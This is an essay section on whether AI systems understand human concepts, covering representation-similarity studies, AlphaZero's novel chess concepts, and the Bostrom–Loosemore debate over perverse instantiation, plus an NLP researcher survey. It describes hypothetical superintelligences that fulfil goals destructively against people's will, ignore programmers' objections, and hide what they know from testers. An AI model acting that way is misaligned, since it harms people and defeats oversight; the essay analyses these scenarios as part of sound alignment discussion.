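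*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models were alike mainly in the layers that process the input, and much less in the layers that turn it into an answer. They were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This suggests that two systems could represent a question the same way but think about it differently.

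The same research found that networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity between trained models is left over from their shared design and data, rather than the result of a common model of reality. The two scores don't establish this. Untrained networks of the same design may resemble one another because none of them has learned anything. Training could replace that similarity with one that does reflect the world, even if the total score fell.

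*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a network's state may correlate with several features of the world, just as a frog's response correlates with both flies and other small dark things. Two networks can therefore have similar states without representing the same thing. The paper recommends looking at what a system uses its representations for, as researchers did when they altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

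Even strong convergence among current networks would be limited evidence about a superintelligence. Many of these networks learned from text that people wrote and pictures that people took, so they may be alike because they have all picked up human concepts. That would be some evidence that language models understand us, but it would tell us little about a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

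### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the impression that it brought an "alien" form of intuition to the game. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside it for concepts that did not appear in human play, then tried to teach some of them to four chess grandmasters. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters did better on new positions that involved the same concepts.

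People could therefore learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts that were new to them. But the researchers had selected concepts that seemed teachable, so the experiment doesn't show that people could learn all of them. Chess is also a small subject, and the result of a game shows who played better. It would be much harder to tell whether a machine's unfamiliar concept about politics was good.

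John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim have argued that human vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI, and that people should develop new words for machine concepts. Scientists similarly coin words for things that nobody had noticed before, but the approach would work only for concepts that people could learn to use.

A superintelligence could have both human concepts and concepts that no human language can express. An astronomer who thinks of sunset in terms of the Earth's rotation still knows what a child means by "the sun went down". Similarly, a machine might understand the word "grief" as we do, because it needs the concept to deal with people, while doing much of its thinking with concepts we can't express, in which case it would understand us better than we understood it.

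A machine's concept of grief, like its concept of water, might also differ slightly from ours. This seems most likely if engineers first train a system on human text and then train it for much longer on tasks where success doesn't depend on human judgement. Such a difference could be hard to find, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen as models grow.

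### Understanding an instruction and following it

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine carries out an instruction in a way that defeats the instruction's purpose. In one example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. A better grasp of language would prevent this if the machine had misunderstood the instruction, but it may have understood.

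Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a similar scenario, in which programmers design a superintelligence to maximise human happiness and it decides to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself because the machine is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this.

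Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that a machine never doubts a conclusion it has reached. A real superintelligence would know that its concepts were imprecise and that its reasoning and design could contain errors. It should therefore treat the programmers' objection to the jars as evidence that something had gone wrong. He predicts that a machine with this contradiction in its design would notice it and modify itself to be safe.

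The usual reply is that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care. A simple model of decision-making shows that this is at least consistent. The machine chooses the action a that has the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

P stands for the machine's beliefs about what would happen, and U measures how well each outcome achieves its goal. Suppose that U counts smiles, that paralysing people's faces would produce 8 billion of them, and that curing diseases would produce 5 billion. The machine might be 99% sure that its programmers would be horrified by the first plan, but this belief affects its choice only if their horror would change the number of smiles. More intelligence would make P more accurate but wouldn't change U. Self-doubt wouldn't change U either, because U isn't a conclusion that the machine reached and could reconsider.

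Loosemore has a stronger point about how machines are built. The model above keeps goals and beliefs apart, whereas he expects real intelligence to consist of many weak constraints that shape thought and motivation together. He points out that all the general intelligences alive when he wrote, about seven billion people, worked like this. Language models are also closer to this description than to a logical machine with an explicit goal, so their understanding of "happiness" could influence what they try to achieve. But this design doesn't guarantee that understanding will shape goals. People often understand what others want without wanting it themselves, as the swindler who targets the grieving woman does.

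Whether a system's makers can use its understanding of language to set its goals depends on when it acquires them. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a forum post that discusses Mitchell's objection, explains that if a machine might suddenly become superintelligent, its makers would have to specify its goals before it started learning, when it did not yet understand their words. The post argues that deep networks don't seem to improve this abruptly below the human level, so people may be able to use what a partly trained system already understands. Language model training already resembles this, since a network has learned a great deal about the word "helpful" before anyone rates its answers. However, raters reward what they approve of, which may differ from what they would want if they knew more.

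Both sides of this argument expect a superintelligence to know what its programmers meant, but they disagree about what it would do with that knowledge. Disobedience is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. A child who is told to tidy her room and hides the mess under the bed does so because she understood the instruction. Obedience isn't conclusive evidence of understanding either, since a thermostat follows its setting without understanding it.

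A better test would be to ask the machine which of several outcomes the speaker would accept as fulfilling her request. If it answers correctly and then brings about a different outcome, the problem isn't its comprehension. Wrong answers would be harder to interpret, because a machine that didn't share the speaker's goals might have reasons to hide what it knew.

### What language researchers believe

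*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of 480 people agreed, and 49% disagreed, that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" if it had enough data and computing power. The survey included separate questions about models that also learn from images or physical sensors, and about whether text-only tests can measure understanding.

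Even a random sample of this size could easily be off by four or five percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Most respondents were academics, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. The percentages also leave out anyone who answered that the question was ill-posed, which is a reasonable answer to a question about understanding.

The researchers were poor judges of one another's opinions. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Those who felt completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors, averaging about 21 percentage points. So a researcher's impression of what "most experts" think about machine understanding may be unreliable.

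The survey respondents' forecasts also deserve some caution. Half of the respondents thought that computers would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammatical categories, to solve some important problems. Language models have since improved enormously without such representations. The survey also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so many respondents may have changed their minds.

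An even split among people who know how language models work suggests that the technical facts don't settle whether a model could understand language. Anyone who says that a language model obviously understands, or obviously can't because it only predicts words, has to explain why so many specialists disagree. But knowing how the models work doesn't give specialists authority over what should count as understanding. Two of them could have expected a machine with the same abilities and inner workings, and still given different answers because they meant different things by "understanding".
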